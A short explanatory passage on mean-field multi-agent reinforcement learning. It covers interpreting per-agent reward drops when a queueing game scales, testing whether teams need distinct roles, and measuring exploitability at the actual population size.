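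This comparison makes sense only if the task scales with the population. In Yang's queueing game, the trained policy's reward per agent fell by almost half when the population doubled from 50 to 100. The queue capacities grew in proportion to the population, but the service rates apparently did not, so each agent probably waited longer. Such a drop is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the mean-field approximation.

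A designer can test whether a small team needs separate roles by retraining it with identity labels or assigning the roles by hand, then comparing the returns. A clear improvement means that the shared policy is limiting the team's performance. If labels are impractical, the designer can instead let agents observe the current distribution while they work, so that they can correct an uneven split.

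In a competitive task, the designer should also measure exploitability at the real population size by retraining one agent. In the six-state game, even a simple learner would soon discover that A yields a higher reward than the coin toss. No simulation of the infinite population would reveal this.
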